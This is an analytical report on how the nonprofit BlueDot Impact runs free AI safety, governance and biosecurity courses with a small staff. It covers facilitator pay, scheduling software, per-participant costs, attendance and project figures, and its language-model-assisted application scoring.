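# How BlueDot Impact runs AI safety courses for thousands of people with a small staff

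## What BlueDot runs, and the case for doing it with few staff

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. AI safety means research, policy and other work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. The organisation began as reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021 and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. Over 10,000 people have taken its courses, according to its *About us* page. For most of its history, a handful of employees ran the courses, relying on software for much of the administration and on facilitators, who are part-time contractors or volunteers, to lead discussions rather than lecture.

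### What a participant does

Most people start with AGI Strategy, an introduction to where AI development is heading, what could go wrong and what might steer it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) Applicants give their availability on a form, and BlueDot tries to place them in a group of about eight people, called a cohort. According to the timetable in BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, each unit takes five hours, with three for reading and writing and two for a Zoom discussion with the cohort and its facilitator. Participants either take one unit a week for five weeks or finish the course in five days. The course is free and requires no particular background, and those who complete it get a certificate.

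The other group courses follow much the same pattern, with two to three hours of reading before each discussion, according to BlueDot Impact's summary of its catalogue. Frontier AI Governance takes 25 hours, and Technical AI Safety and Biosecurity take 30 each. People who can code may go on to a 30-hour project course, where they attempt a piece of safety research or engineering and meet an expert mentor every week. BlueDot also offers a two-hour course, The Future of AI, which people work through alone. It can add another thousand participants at almost no extra cost, whereas the group courses need another group, and someone to lead it, for every eight participants they add.

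Courses have become shorter. In a report on its work in 2023, BlueDot Impact described a commitment of about five hours a week for two to three months, or about 40 to 65 hours in total. A group course now takes 25 or 30 hours. The headline figure of "people trained" therefore represents less teaching per person than it did three years ago, and it may include people who did not finish.

### From a Cambridge reading group to 10,000 people

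In November 2020, organisers at EA Cambridge, a local group in the effective altruism movement, were unhappy with the city's AI safety discussion group. Newcomers lacked the background to follow it and stopped coming, while experienced members learned little from it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo offered to write a structured curriculum. Between January and March 2021, he and another researcher, Evan Hubinger, each tried it out on five leaders of AI safety groups, partly so that the ten could lead groups themselves in later rounds.

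The organisers expected about 50 applications for the summer round and received around 260. They admitted 168 participants and found 28 facilitators, one for every six people. Groups met for 90 minutes a week for seven weeks, with about two hours of reading beforehand and an optional four-week project at the end. The supply of facilitators helped determine how many people the organisers could admit, and much of the administrative work during the course was finding another group for anyone who had missed a session. BlueDot has worked against both limits ever since.

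The people who had run these rounds and a similar course on alternative proteins founded BlueDot in August 2022. They explained in the founding announcement that a separate organisation would let them focus only on courses. In 2023 they added courses on AI governance and biosecurity and moved to London.

Staff numbers are harder to trace than participant numbers, because most come from undated recruitment pages and blog posts. In one post, BlueDot Impact called itself "a 5-person team" that trains thousands of people a year. It probably wrote this in late 2025, since it mentions the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment and says AGI Strategy launched two months earlier. It had seven staff around the start of 2026, according to its *Work with us* page, though its *Head of Operations* advertisement from the same period said the staff had doubled from four to eight in four months. By November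 2026 it had 20.

| When | Staff | People trained, by BlueDot's count | Money raised in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Same number as a year earlier | Over 2,000 since 2022 (AI safety courses) | No figure |
| 2025, before AGI Strategy began | No figure | About 5,000 | No figure |
| Late 2025 | 5 | "1,000s" a year | $34 million |
| About the start of 2026 | 7 or 8 | Over 6,000 | No figure |
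| November 2026 | 20 | Over 10,000 | $71 million |
| Plan for the following 12 months | 50 | No figure | No figure |

If the late-2025 date is right, BlueDot raised more in the following year than in all the years before it.

BlueDot's participant counts are hard to reconcile. The report on 2023 gives over 2,000 graduates of the AI safety courses since 2022. BlueDot's current history lists only 1,300 participants for those two years, 400 in 2022 and 900 in 2023, though there should be more participants than graduates. The 400 is for the first course, so it may leave out later courses that year. The history then gives 3,500 for 2024. If that is a yearly figure, the sum is 4,800, close to the 5,000 BlueDot was claiming in 2025. It would also be plausible as a running total, since it falls between 2,000 and 5,000, but then the 900 for 2023 makes no sense. The AGI Strategy page currently has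 "10,000+ alumni" in one place and 12,000 people trained in another. The rough size of the total is believable, but growth rates calculated from these figures are unreliable.

### The argument for a small staff

BlueDot doesn't appear to have written down its full case for running courses with few staff, so the version below is reconstructed from its announcements, its report on 2023 and its job advertisements.

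1. AI safety needs many more workers, and soon.
2. Introductory teaching can follow a standard form.
3. Facilitators and software can absorb growth in numbers.
4. Teaching quality and the selection of participants survive that growth.
5. Enough graduates then do useful work.

If all five are true, a few employees can do a good deal about a large shortage of people.

BlueDot has been most explicit about the shortage. In the late-2025 post it estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and that the number had to reach 100,000 by 2030 "to prevent worst-case scenarios". That is a fifty-fold increase, so the field would have to more than double every year. The post gives no calculation for the target. BlueDot came closest to one in an earlier 2025 post, where it argued for what it called defence in depth, meaning five layers of protection that range from preventing the training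 of dangerous models to helping society withstand the damage they might do. It argued that each layer needs dozens of kinds of specialist, including treaty negotiators, chip security experts, interpretability researchers and crisis responders. This is a reasonable argument for a broad range of specialists, but it doesn't show that the field needs 100,000 people.

The field is far from that path. In an interview that BlueDot Impact published on 20 October 2026, its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, estimated that "something like two to three thousand" people work full-time on making AI go well. Compared with the earlier estimate, the field has grown by at most half in about a year. Even if all 10,000 people BlueDot has trained took jobs in the field, they would fill a tenth of the target.

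Standard teaching is the premise with the most direct evidence, because other groups can teach BlueDot's material without its staff present. The founding announcement promised "professional, scalable and high-quality courses", and by the end of 2023 BlueDot estimated that over 100 local groups were using its curricula for their own courses, without much encouragement. A later example is AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course*, which takes 10 to 12 people through BlueDot's curriculum on five Monday evenings in November and December 2026. It meets in person with a local facilitator, and offers sessions in French if enough people want them.

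BlueDot still needs staff to write and update its courses, though. After OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, BlueDot's staff decided that their courses were not comprehensive enough for what was coming. They interviewed more than 50 experts, drew up a new set of courses, and set out to hire a specialist to design and run each track. A standard curriculum reduces the work of running each new group, but not the work of rewriting the curriculum, which this subject often requires.

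The claim that facilitators and software can absorb growth rests mainly on BlueDot's account of 2023. BlueDot reported that it could launch a course every four or five months at the start of that year and every month by the end, with the same number of staff. It credited this largely to tools such as one that handled group switches automatically. The current history dates monthly courses to 2025, so BlueDot seems to have been able to launch courses monthly well before it regularly did so.

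Software can take over the administration, but the discussions still need people, and BlueDot's staff stays small because most of those people are not part of it. A recruiter's advertisement, Jack & Jill's *Course Operations Lead at BlueDot Impact*, described an organisation growing from 3,000 participants a year to over 10,000. In groups of eight, 10,000 people make 1,250 groups. If each group has five two-hour discussions, that comes to 12,500 hours, about what seven full-time employees work in a year, before anyone prepares a session or answers a message. BlueDot had about seven staff when it set out to expand. From 2024, some facilitators were teaching fellows, who led five to ten groups each on short contracts.

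BlueDot has mostly asserted, rather than argued, that quality holds up. In its report on 2023, it called each course "a better experience for students" than before, in the same sentence as the faster schedule. It also hoped to attract "the most motivated, thoughtful and action-driven people in the world", while on its AGI Strategy page it tells people who are unsure whether they fit to apply anyway. BlueDot can encourage these people to apply and still be selective if somebody reads the applications carefully. In its advertisement for a recruiter, it sought someone who could get through more than 100 a day. That leaves less than five minutes for each in an eight-hour day, even if the recruiter does nothing else.

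BlueDot's purpose depends on the last premise. BlueDot acknowledged in its report on 2023 that the impact of a course "relies on alumni taking action". In 2025 it counted around 1,000 of its roughly 5,000 graduates in high-impact jobs, but that figure alone doesn't show how many would have got such jobs without the courses.

Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that a small staff can be enough, not that it is better than a large one. To show that a small staff is better, BlueDot would need some reason to think that another salary would achieve less than the same money spent elsewhere, or that hiring takes up more of its managers' attention than it frees. This question hardly arose when BlueDot was living on a few million dollars, but it matters now that BlueDot has raised $71 million.

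### Why BlueDot is growing

BlueDot is choosing to hire, and has never presented smallness as an aim in itself. In its report on 2023, it treated an unchanged headcount as a sign of efficiency. On its recruitment pages in early 2026, it used its small size to attract applicants, telling them that by joining now they could shape what the organisation becomes. It has kept its early dislike of rules, and its expense policy is still only five words, "act in BlueDot's best interest".

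BlueDot Impact's reasons for expanding have more to do with the work around its courses than with the courses themselves. Its *Community & Operations Generalist* advertisement said "A course alone isn't enough", because people also need to feel connected and supported before they act. The Head of Operations advertisement listed a new office in San Francisco, a residence programme for 10 to 20 founders at a time, and an expected staff of more than 25 within a year. Erwan's strategy post of 12 September 2026 is subtitled "The most important problems still need owners", and BlueDot Impact's *About this blog* summarises the strategy as making sure that those problems have capable owners.

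An owner in this sense is someone who takes charge of a whole problem, and finding one takes a lot of staff time. According to the late-2025 post, BlueDot wanted founders for a single project to stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic. Its staff spent three weeks on the problem and interviewed experts more than 50 times, then sought out experienced entrepreneurs one at a time, with a personal pitch for each. This work can't be standardised, and facilitators can't do it on short contracts. An organisation that believes a few exceptional people matter most will come to use its courses partly to find them, and will then need staff to work with them.

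The staff list fits this reading. Of the 20 posts that BlueDot Impact lists, seven are in courses, five are in grants and special projects, and eight are spread across leadership, in-person programmes, operations and a team called Talent Investing. The course team alone is about as large as the entire organisation was at the start of 2026. BlueDot's totals are too loose for an exact count, but if it trained 4,000 to 6,000 people over the year, that is 200 to 300 per employee, or roughly 570 to 860 per member of the course team. With five staff and 3,000 participants a year, the whole organisation would have trained 600 per employee. By this crude measure, BlueDot still runs its courses with as few staff per participant as it did before the money arrived, and most of the new posts are for other work.

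## How staff, facilitators and software divide the work, and what it costs

BlueDot's best-documented course run is its AI alignment course of March 2024, which had eight weeks of discussions on technical AI safety and then a project. Jones (2024), one of the organisers, reviewed the run task by task in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*. He wrote the review mainly for himself and a colleague, to find out what they could make easier, and it discusses failures much more frankly than BlueDot's announcements do.

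### One course run, task by task

Over a thousand people applied by the 7 February deadline, and staff had answered all of them by 16 February. Staff still decided on every application themselves, although an AI system had begun to score the applications. Successful applicants confirmed their place by entering their free hours on a web page, and a scheduling program sorted them into groups by free time and experience. The first groups met on 27 February, 20 days after applications closed. For the June run, BlueDot cut that gap to 15 days.

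| Task | What software did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Availability and scheduling | Collected free hours and proposed groups | Staff found places for people who offered few hours or answered late |
| Calendar invitations | Added each discussion to participants' calendars | Staff resent invitations that had not arrived |
| Attendance | Sent people to the right Zoom room and recorded who came | Staff reviewed the figures |
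| Group switches | Handled 85% of requests | Staff handled 15% |
| Closing small groups | Helped to move and notify the members | Staff chose which groups to close |
| Messages | Ran a trial chatbot | Staff dealt with about 300 requests by email and 250 on Slack |
| Discussions | Provided session plans and links | Facilitators led them |
| Curriculum | Drafted some comprehension questions | Staff chose readings, wrote exercises and revised both |

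At the start of 2023, staff did most of this by hand. BlueDot Impact described the course at that time as a static web page, and staff had no idea whether participants were doing the reading. They didn't track attendance, apart from patchy reports from the groups. Each time a participant switched groups, staff spent 5 to 10 minutes updating the records, the Slack channel and the calendar event. This helps explain why BlueDot could not yet launch courses monthly.

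Attendance records also let staff see when a group was about to become too small, so they could move people into it or close it. This got easier as the course grew, because someone who had to leave a group could usually find another at a suitable time. Jones generally limited groups to eight or nine people and raised the limit when staff received too many requests to switch. He also ran each teaching week from Sunday to Saturday, so that a participant who was away for one weekend could join a group on the weekend before or after.

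### What automatic switching saved

Participants asked to change groups 1,052 times during the run. Staff handled 15% of the requests, or about 158, and software handled the other 894. At the old rate of 5 to 10 minutes each, those 894 would have taken 75 to 149 hours, or two to four weeks of full-time work for one person.

The actual saving is probably smaller, because BlueDot is unlikely to have received as many as 1,052 requests under the old system. People switch more often when they can do it with a few clicks than when they must write to an organiser and wait. Requests for staff to move people also fell considerably during the run when BlueDot began to require a reason, though Jones suspected that some people missed the session instead.

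The requests that still reach staff are also the slowest to settle. Most come from people who can't make any of the sessions on offer, so staff must choose between overfilling a group and putting a beginner among experienced people, and often there is no good session. Five to ten minutes is therefore probably too low for the remaining 158. Jones guessed that a tool that suggested suitable groups would save 30 to 50% of the time these requests took. BlueDot's report on 2023 described switching as "fully automated", but a few months later staff were still handling about one request in seven.

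### What the software cost in return

Some of those 158 requests reached staff only because the course hub was unreliable. The hub was the website where participants found their readings, wrote their exercises and changed groups. It often loaded too slowly to show which sessions were open, and at one point automatic switching broke and staff got a large number of requests. Hub bugs were the most common complaint in the end-of-course survey, appearing in 16% of responses.

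Participants were particularly annoyed to lose exercise answers they had already submitted. BlueDot advised them to keep copies elsewhere, and many stopped trusting the hub with their answers. As a result, Jones lacked much of the evidence he needed to judge whether the exercises were clear. He also had to export participants' ratings of the readings by hand, because the hub and BlueDot's course-design tools did not share data properly.

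A new tool was meant to remove anyone who missed two discussions in a row. Because of a bug, it removed some people who should have stayed and emailed them about it, and staff had to deal with the confused replies. Absences did not clearly fall, though Jones thought the bug might have hidden a benefit. Very few people complained when the tool removed them correctly.

BlueDot responded by building more software. In October 2024 its employee Li-Lian Ang explained on BlueDot Impact's *Blog* why it had spent three months making its own learning platform instead of buying one. If one person worked on it full-time, that is about 500 hours, more than three times the highest estimate of the time automatic switching saved in the March run. BlueDot can spread that time over many course runs. In its mid-2024 advertisement, *AI Governance Teaching Fellow*, BlueDot said it planned to run each of its three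 courses every four months, which makes nine runs a year. An organisation that runs one or two courses a year would struggle to justify the same work.

### What facilitators do, and what BlueDot pays them

Facilitators still do a lot of routine work by hand. In *How I facilitate*, a guide BlueDot Impact published in August 2026, Chris Strahle describes reminding the group about the reading two days before each session, writing out answers to the exercises in advance, and joining the call five minutes early. During the discussion, Strahle keeps time, raises a virtual hand when someone has talked for a minute or two, and moves silently between breakout rooms. Strahle used to let unprepared participants sit and listen, but now makes them reschedule because they disrupted the session and often came unprepared again. A facilitator can insist on this only if rescheduling is easy, so the switching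 tool probably helps the teaching as well as saving staff time.

BlueDot and the Cambridge group before it have offered facilitators pay since the beginning of 2022, whereas facilitators at EA Virtual Programs, which runs online courses on effective altruism, are volunteers.

The 28 facilitators of summer 2021 were probably unpaid, because the organisers' account of that round mentions pay only for the next one. *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals Programme* (Jamie B, 2021) offered £800 for that next round, from January to March 2022. The work was about four hours a week for eight weeks, which comes to £25 an hour. The decision to pay seems to have been made late, because Ngo (2021) added it to the call for facilitators in *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* on 10 December, five days before applications closed. He estimated the work at two to three hours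 a week, but four is the better estimate, because the summer's facilitators had reported spending 2.6 hours a week on top of a 90-minute discussion.

By March 2025, facilitators earned £1,180 for each group, according to AI Safety Fundamentals, the brand under which BlueDot then ran its AI safety courses. They received £80 for each of three training units and eight discussions, and £60 for an icebreaker and for each of four project meetings. BlueDot said this came to £27 to £40 an hour, which assumes that a discussion takes two to three hours including preparation. On the same page, however, BlueDot told applicants to expect five hours of work a week, which would make the rate for a discussion £16 an hour.

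BlueDot Impact's *Facilitator* listing, online in April 2026, offers $250 a session for three hours of preparation and two of discussion, or $50 an hour. Facilitators get $150 a session for each additional group, since most of the preparation is already done. BlueDot also pays $250 for one-to-one mentoring and similar work with promising participants. Pay per session has more than doubled since early 2025, but courses are now so much shorter that a group costs BlueDot less, at $1,250 for the five sessions of AGI Strategy compared with roughly $1,500 before.

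Most facilitators in 2024 took one or two groups. Teaching fellows took five to ten and earned £4,900 to £9,600 for 16 weeks at 15 to 30 hours a week, or about £20 an hour. At early 2025 rates, an ordinary facilitator would have earned £4,940 for five groups and £9,640 for ten. BlueDot Impact also expected fellows to help improve the curriculum and offer participants one-to-one calls, apparently for almost no extra pay. In return, it could offer the prospect of year-round work.

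### The cost of one more participant

Most of the cost of adding a group is the facilitator's pay. For AGI Strategy, the 2026 rates give the following amounts per head.

| | Pay for five sessions | Ten people | Eight people | Six people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator's first group | $1,250 | $125 | $156 | $208 |
| Each additional group | $750 | $75 | $94 | $125 |

Technical AI Safety and Biosecurity have six sessions, so they cost a fifth more. Adding a person to a group that still has room costs almost nothing, but a group that shrinks from ten people to six costs two-thirds more per person. This gives BlueDot a financial reason, as well as an educational one, to merge small groups. It adjusts the facilitator's pay when it merges groups.

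Facilitators for 10,000 participants in groups of eight would cost about $1.6 million if each led a single group and $1.1 million if each led five. BlueDot has raised $71 million, so it can afford this, and a shortage of suitable people is more likely to limit it. In its facilitator listing, BlueDot asks for direct experience in AI safety or biosecurity and knowledge well beyond the curriculum, and says it does not want anyone who sees the job as "low-effort passive income".

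The full cost of a course is higher because it includes staff, software and marketing. BlueDot also spends small sums on participants. In the March 2024 run it spent £261 on better microphones for seven people whose poor sound might have spoiled the discussion for others, and it expected to spend about £2,250 on project grants, including processing time. BlueDot put its cost per student in 2022 at £440. The $71 million works out at $7,100 for each of the 10,000 people trained, which far overstates the cost per participant because the total includes money for grants and other programmes, and presumably a good deal that BlueDot has not yet spent.

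Participants pay none of this. In 2024, BlueDot considered charging them, to depend less on grants and to find out whether people valued the courses enough to pay. Jones reports that staff asked applicants what price would be low enough to make them doubt the course's quality, and what price would be too high for them to buy it. The lower limits ran from $10 to $500 and the upper limits from $85 to $2,000, so some applicants would distrust a price that others would find too high. Several very strong candidates said any cost would be an obstacle, and this was especially common among students and civil servants. Former participants valued the courses much more highly than applicants did, but they had little reason to pay for a course they had already finished.

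The $85 limit is below even the lowest marginal cost of a facilitator's first group today, so a fee that covered the facilitator would have turned some people away. Civil servants are among the people a course on AI governance most needs to reach. But because places are free, BlueDot lacks the evidence that a price would have given it, and it must satisfy its funders rather than its participants to stay in business.

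### Using what others have written

BlueDot inherited a way of making courses that saved work by assigning existing texts. For the 2022 round, Ngo built each week from a few papers, blog posts or book chapters, with a reading time for each. He added a summary of the key ideas, exercises and discussion questions. The week on how AI systems might acquire harmful goals, for instance, had four core readings that took just under two hours. When a reader pointed out that all four made the disputable assumption that an AGI would have large-scale goals, Ngo agreed and replaced one with a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He could make the correction in minutes, but only because somebody had already written a suitable text, and he said that finding one was the bottleneck.

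An earlier project, RAISE, shows how much harder it is to write a course from scratch. It spent about two years on an online AI safety course and closed in June 2019. According to its founder's *RAISE post-mortem* (2019) on the forum LessWrong, more than 80 volunteers signed up to write material, but most did not turn up consistently, and RAISE gradually switched to paying people. It could afford about one full-time worker at a low wage and never had more than two months' funding in hand. Work went much faster after cheap shared housing allowed the team to grow to about four people, but two funders then turned RAISE down.

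In November 2021 the founder of RAISE added a note to the post-mortem, attributing the Cambridge course's success mainly to its use of existing materials rather than to more money or more senior people. Existing materials, the founder wrote, made a course "orders of magnitude easier" to produce. This is probably right about the workload, but the projects differed in other ways too. RAISE's founder admitted to having few connections and little technical understanding at the start, whereas an experienced AI researcher designed the Cambridge curriculum. RAISE also used some existing materials. It distilled one set of lessons from research papers, but according to *RAISE is launching their MVP* it largely adapted another from a series of posts by the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

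In the March 2024 run, the curriculum took up more staff time than any other task, partly because Jones could find no excellent existing introduction to several core topics. These included scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network). BlueDot wrote some texts itself, and participants often rated them among the best on the course. Jones expected the next run to need 70 to 80% less curriculum work because five of the eight sessions could stay mostly as they were, but BlueDot loses that saving when it replaces the course.

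Language models helped only a little with this work in early 2024. When staff asked for readings, the models usually invented them. They also often got technical ideas wrong in drafts. They were more useful for writing comprehension questions. About half the questions were vague or irrelevant and about 30% were wrong, but staff could generate many and keep the good ones. These results don't show what current models can do.

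BlueDot doesn't seem to have published an account of how it now uses AI to run its courses. In the August 2026 guide, Strahle mentions AI only as something participants might test their ideas on before a session. *Claudifying program operations at HIP* describes how High Impact Professionals, a comparable nonprofit, listed about 350 tasks for one round of its career programme and is teaching Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, to do the recurring ones. Many of the jobs BlueDot's staff did by hand in March 2024, such as resending invitations and exporting feedback, are similar to these recurring tasks.

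BlueDot saves even more when other people run its courses. In *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, Landes told local groups they could use the curricula without asking, provided they credited BlueDot and ran the course under their own name. They can also get the discussion documents, facilitator training materials and almost all of the software. The group in Montréal adds almost nothing to BlueDot's costs, whereas its five sessions would have cost $1,250 at BlueDot's rates.

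BlueDot keeps its costs low by giving local groups very little help. It does not host the software for them or provide technical support beyond the public code site. It tried working more closely with a few groups, but they wanted their own readings, facilitators or meeting places, and coordinating these differences could take more work than it saved. Groups that want more help can ask to run an official BlueDot course, with certificates and career support for the participants. BlueDot then pays the facilitator its normal rate and puts every participant through its own application process, which loses most of the saving.

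## Effects on teaching quality and on who is admitted

BlueDot would ideally judge a course by how much good its graduates go on to do, but this takes years to see and is hard to attribute to the course. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) used measures available within months: attendance, the number and quality of participants' projects, and how well participants seemed to understand the material.

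These measures of teaching quality are all incomplete. People can attend a discussion without preparing for it or learning much from it. Jones (2024) explained in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that project counts leave out some strong participants. Some senior people saw no need for a project because they did similar work in their jobs, and a participant in national security could not share the result. Project ratings depend on the judges, who partly reward clear writing. Staff assessed understanding mainly from interviews, exercises and facilitators' comments, so the people who designed the course also judged whether it had worked.

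### Attendance and projects

Jones's figures cover three runs of the alignment course.

| | Early 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended the last session before projects | About 44% | 71% or 74% | 67% |
| Submitted a project | 17% | 36% | 50% |
| Share of projects rated high-quality | No figure | 42% | 56% |
| Participants with a high-quality project | No figure | 15% | 28% |

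Jones gave March 2024 attendance as 74% in one review and 71% in the next, apparently for the same session. He thought attendance slipped in June because the course was a week longer.

These are good figures for a free online course. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, compared them with completion rates of 2 to 15% for eight-week online courses. But many such courses let anyone enrol, whereas BlueDot selects its participants, so its own pandemics course of October 2023 is a fairer comparison. In that course, 62% of participants attended the last learning session and 25% submitted a project.

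Almost all the extra projects in June met the high-quality standard. The share of participants who submitted a project below it rose only from 21% in March to 22% in June. This is impressive if the judges were equally strict both times. However, June was the first run for which BlueDot formally recruited judges, rather than relying on staff, facilitators and contacts. Jones does not mention checking the new judges' ratings against the old ones.

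### Why more people finished projects

In March, BlueDot put participants into new groups for the project phase. Attendance fell from 74% at the last learning session to 54% at the first project meeting, and one facilitator found the new groups much less engaged. In June, BlueDot kept participants in the same groups and gave them examples of good projects, templates for proposals and write-ups, regular goals, and clearer instructions for commenting on each other's work. Jones thought these changes might explain the improvement but wasn't sure which had mattered.

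Two successive runs can't settle this, because BlueDot changed several things at once and the participants were different people. June applicants filled in a clearer form, and some had seen better advertisements. In March, 27% of PhD students submitted a high-quality project, compared with 6% of postdocs and professors, so a few more PhD students would have raised the average even if the teaching had stayed the same. In June, BlueDot also publicised the judging criteria earlier, which may have improved the scores more than the research did.

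The case for stable groups is the strongest, because BlueDot also kept groups together on its AI governance course that spring, and early figures suggested that more people continued into the project phase. BlueDot could have tested the idea properly by reshuffling half the groups in a single run and keeping the rest together.

Letting participants switch groups easily saves staff a lot of work, but it makes it hard to keep groups stable. One participant in March counted only two or three regulars in their group. In June, uneven attendance left some groups so small that BlueDot closed them, in one case with little warning. Jones thought the balance between flexibility and stability was about right, and only 2% of survey responses in March included complaints about other people's attendance.

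### What participants learned

Jones judged that participants in the June run picked up knowledge "very well", and most of those he interviewed could recall the gist of the main techniques. He thought BlueDot was doing an "okay, but not excellent" job on motivation and skills. Some participants had not grasped why catastrophic risks mattered, or which parts of AI safety BlueDot thought they should work on. The skills he meant were critical thinking, clear writing and research taste, which is the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones. Hiring managers had told BlueDot that applicants for AI safety jobs often lacked these skills. Jones thought most people's research taste went from poor to okay.

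This pattern is to be expected in a course with few staff. Any number of people can learn a technique from one good article, but someone learning to choose a research question needs an experienced person to look at their ideas. In June, participants got much of their feedback from others in the group, who often worked on different topics, and many wanted more help with programming problems. BlueDot has since made projects a separate course with more individual attention. According to BlueDot Impact's *Mentor* listing, a mentor gives four hours of individual support for each one-hour group meeting.

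Some participants also wanted more disagreement. In Clifford's *Thread*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, two people who had taken an earlier version of the alignment course wished it had spent more time on arguments against AI being an existential risk. One said this was why the course had not changed their mind much. In March 2024, BlueDot's staff found that participants agreed too much in activities where they voted on statements, so they rewrote the statements to be more controversial. Bland statements may be the whole explanation, but a course that selects people for sharing its concerns will also tend to produce agreement.

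BlueDot does not seem to have published attendance or project figures for any course run since June 2024. It probably has them, because it advertised for a course operations lead whose duties included tracking dropouts and participant satisfaction, according to a summary on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. The 2024 figures are a poor guide to the current courses, which have five or six sessions and no project phase.

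### How much depends on the facilitator

In the March 2024 survey, 20% of responses named the facilitators among the most valuable parts of the course, and 50% named the group discussions they led. Jones's review of session recordings suggested that the facilitator's questions made a large difference. Groups had better discussions when the facilitator asked how they could improve a proposal than when the facilitator asked only what was wrong with it. BlueDot then added more of the good questions to the session plans so facilitators did not have to think of them.

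BlueDot also trains facilitators through its *Facilitator Training* course, which combines theory with practical skills. *Unit 2* includes readings on how to ask questions and deal with difficult behaviour. BlueDot has not published evidence that this training improves discussions. The nearest evidence comes from *What we learned from training EA community members*, in which two academics who had worked with BlueDot in early 2023 evaluated their own facilitation course. Their trainees were very confident that it had helped and particularly valued practical exercises followed by quick feedback, but trainees' confidence is weak evidence that the groups they lead will learn more.

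Facilitators still have a lot of freedom. Strahle's guide for BlueDot Impact offers new facilitators a starting point for developing their own style. Besides making unprepared participants reschedule, Strahle has the group divide up the optional topics so that participants can teach each other, and uses the answers they wrote beforehand to challenge what they say. A participant whose facilitator does none of this may get a much weaker course from the same curriculum.

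In its 2026 listing for facilitators, BlueDot Impact asked for experience and subject knowledge, but also for the ability to challenge future leaders and "good taste" in spotting talent. There are probably not enough such people available to lead the 1,250 groups that 10,000 participants a year would need. If each facilitator led one group a year, BlueDot would need about half of the people who work full-time in AI safety, based on its chief executive's estimate of their number.

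Staffing the groups is much easier if a few people facilitate regularly. Jack & Jill put the number of active facilitators at more than 40. Forty people could lead 1,250 five-week groups if each led about three at a time all year, which would take roughly 11 hours a week based on BlueDot's estimates of preparation time. That is a reasonable part-time job for someone between positions or changing career, but a heavy commitment for an established researcher. Someone like Strahle, a doctor and former management consultant who was moving back into biosecurity, can lead an introductory discussion very well. Finding enough facilitators for the technical course will probably be harder, since participants may ask about recent research.

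### How BlueDot chooses participants

A shortage of facilitators limited admissions in 2021 and was still limiting them in March 2024. Jones wrote that BlueDot had debated whether to make room for every good applicant or admit only those it was sure were good, but rarely had the choice in practice.

Applicants answer a few open questions about their experience and plans. BlueDot Impact's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which took effect on 15 October, explains what happens next:

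1. Staff decide what skills and experience suggest that someone will do well on the course, and turn these into a numerical rubric.
2. They score a random sample of applications by hand and check that a language model gives matching scores.
3. The model scores the incoming applications, and staff check some of its scores at random.
4. A person reviews each applicant and makes the decision, using the score and other information.

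BlueDot also flags people who score badly but might still suit the course, and applicants may have a legal right to ask a human to review their score.

BlueDot adopted AI scoring partly because human scorers were slow and inconsistent, according to *ai-evaluator-extension*, its public code for the tool. In a pilot before the March 2024 run, BlueDot found that AI could score applicants as accurately as people, provided the criteria were clear and staff adjusted the instructions. Jones gave no figures for this. He also acknowledged that BlueDot had not rigorously evaluated its safeguards against bias, and asked for ideas on how to do so.

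Even a perfect match with human scores would show only that the model repeats human judgements. When staff ranked applicants from "strong no" to "strong yes" in March 2024, their judgements were not very good at predicting who would do well.

| Result on the course | Ranked "strong yes" | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by their facilitator | 11% | 5% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
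| Missed at most one session | 28% | 30% |

Only the difference in facilitators' recommendations was statistically significant. Jones suspected that the strongest applicants were keener but also busier. The comparison leaves out rejected applicants, so the process may have been better at screening out unsuitable people than at ranking the rest. It still made mistakes in both groups. When Jones looked up a few rejected applicants, he found some now seriously pursuing AI safety work whom BlueDot probably should have accepted.

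### Who gets in

Most rejected applicants were turned down because of what they wrote about their plans. BlueDot Impact's *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications* found that 54% of those rejected for the June 2024 course were too vague about what they would do afterwards and how it would help. Another 35% misunderstood the course, for example because they wanted to apply standard safety methods in an ordinary AI job. Only 5% were in a category mainly made up of people without relevant skills or impressive achievements. A language model sorted the applications into these categories after the decisions, and staff checked samples. The model put each applicant in only one category, so some of those with vague plans may also have had weak experience.

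BlueDot's acceptance rates support the objection that it rewards people who already know the field and how to write about it. One of its made-up examples of a strong applicant is a product manager who has found a suitable vacancy at the AI Safety Institute, a British government body, and discussed it with a recruiter. An equally able applicant who has never heard of the institute couldn't write that answer. In March 2024, BlueDot accepted 63% of applicants who found the course through LessWrong and 58% of those who came from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, but only 14% of those who came from LinkedIn advertisements.

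Familiarity with the field does seem to predict better projects, however. Of the LessWrong participants, 30% submitted a high-quality project, about twice the average. BlueDot accepted only 15% of applicants from Rational Animations, a channel of animated videos, but 45% of those it accepted missed at most one session, compared with 30% overall. This suggests that reading applications carefully can identify good participants among people who know less about the field, but it doesn't show whether BlueDot rejected too many of them.

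BlueDot responds to the objection mainly by publishing what it looks for in applications. It offers sample answers, advises applicants to write in plain English, and tells them to mention informal experience such as blogs and voluntary work. It also removed a question about applicants' universities because the answers predicted little. The guidance should help outsiders who find it before they apply. Human review helps less, because reviewers can't see ability that an applicant has failed to describe, and because BlueDot trains the model to match its staff's scores.

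Some of the remaining bias comes from the need to save staff time. Undergraduates attended fewer sessions than professionals and made far more than their share of the requests that staff handled by hand, so Jones planned to keep giving them lower priority. He decided not to select by country because he thought it would be unfair, although 94% of strong participants came from richer countries, compared with 81% of the others. But he planned to use writing quality to decide borderline cases, which could disadvantage people who write in a second language. He recognised that the evidence for using writing quality was partly circular, because judges had marked the projects for clear communication.

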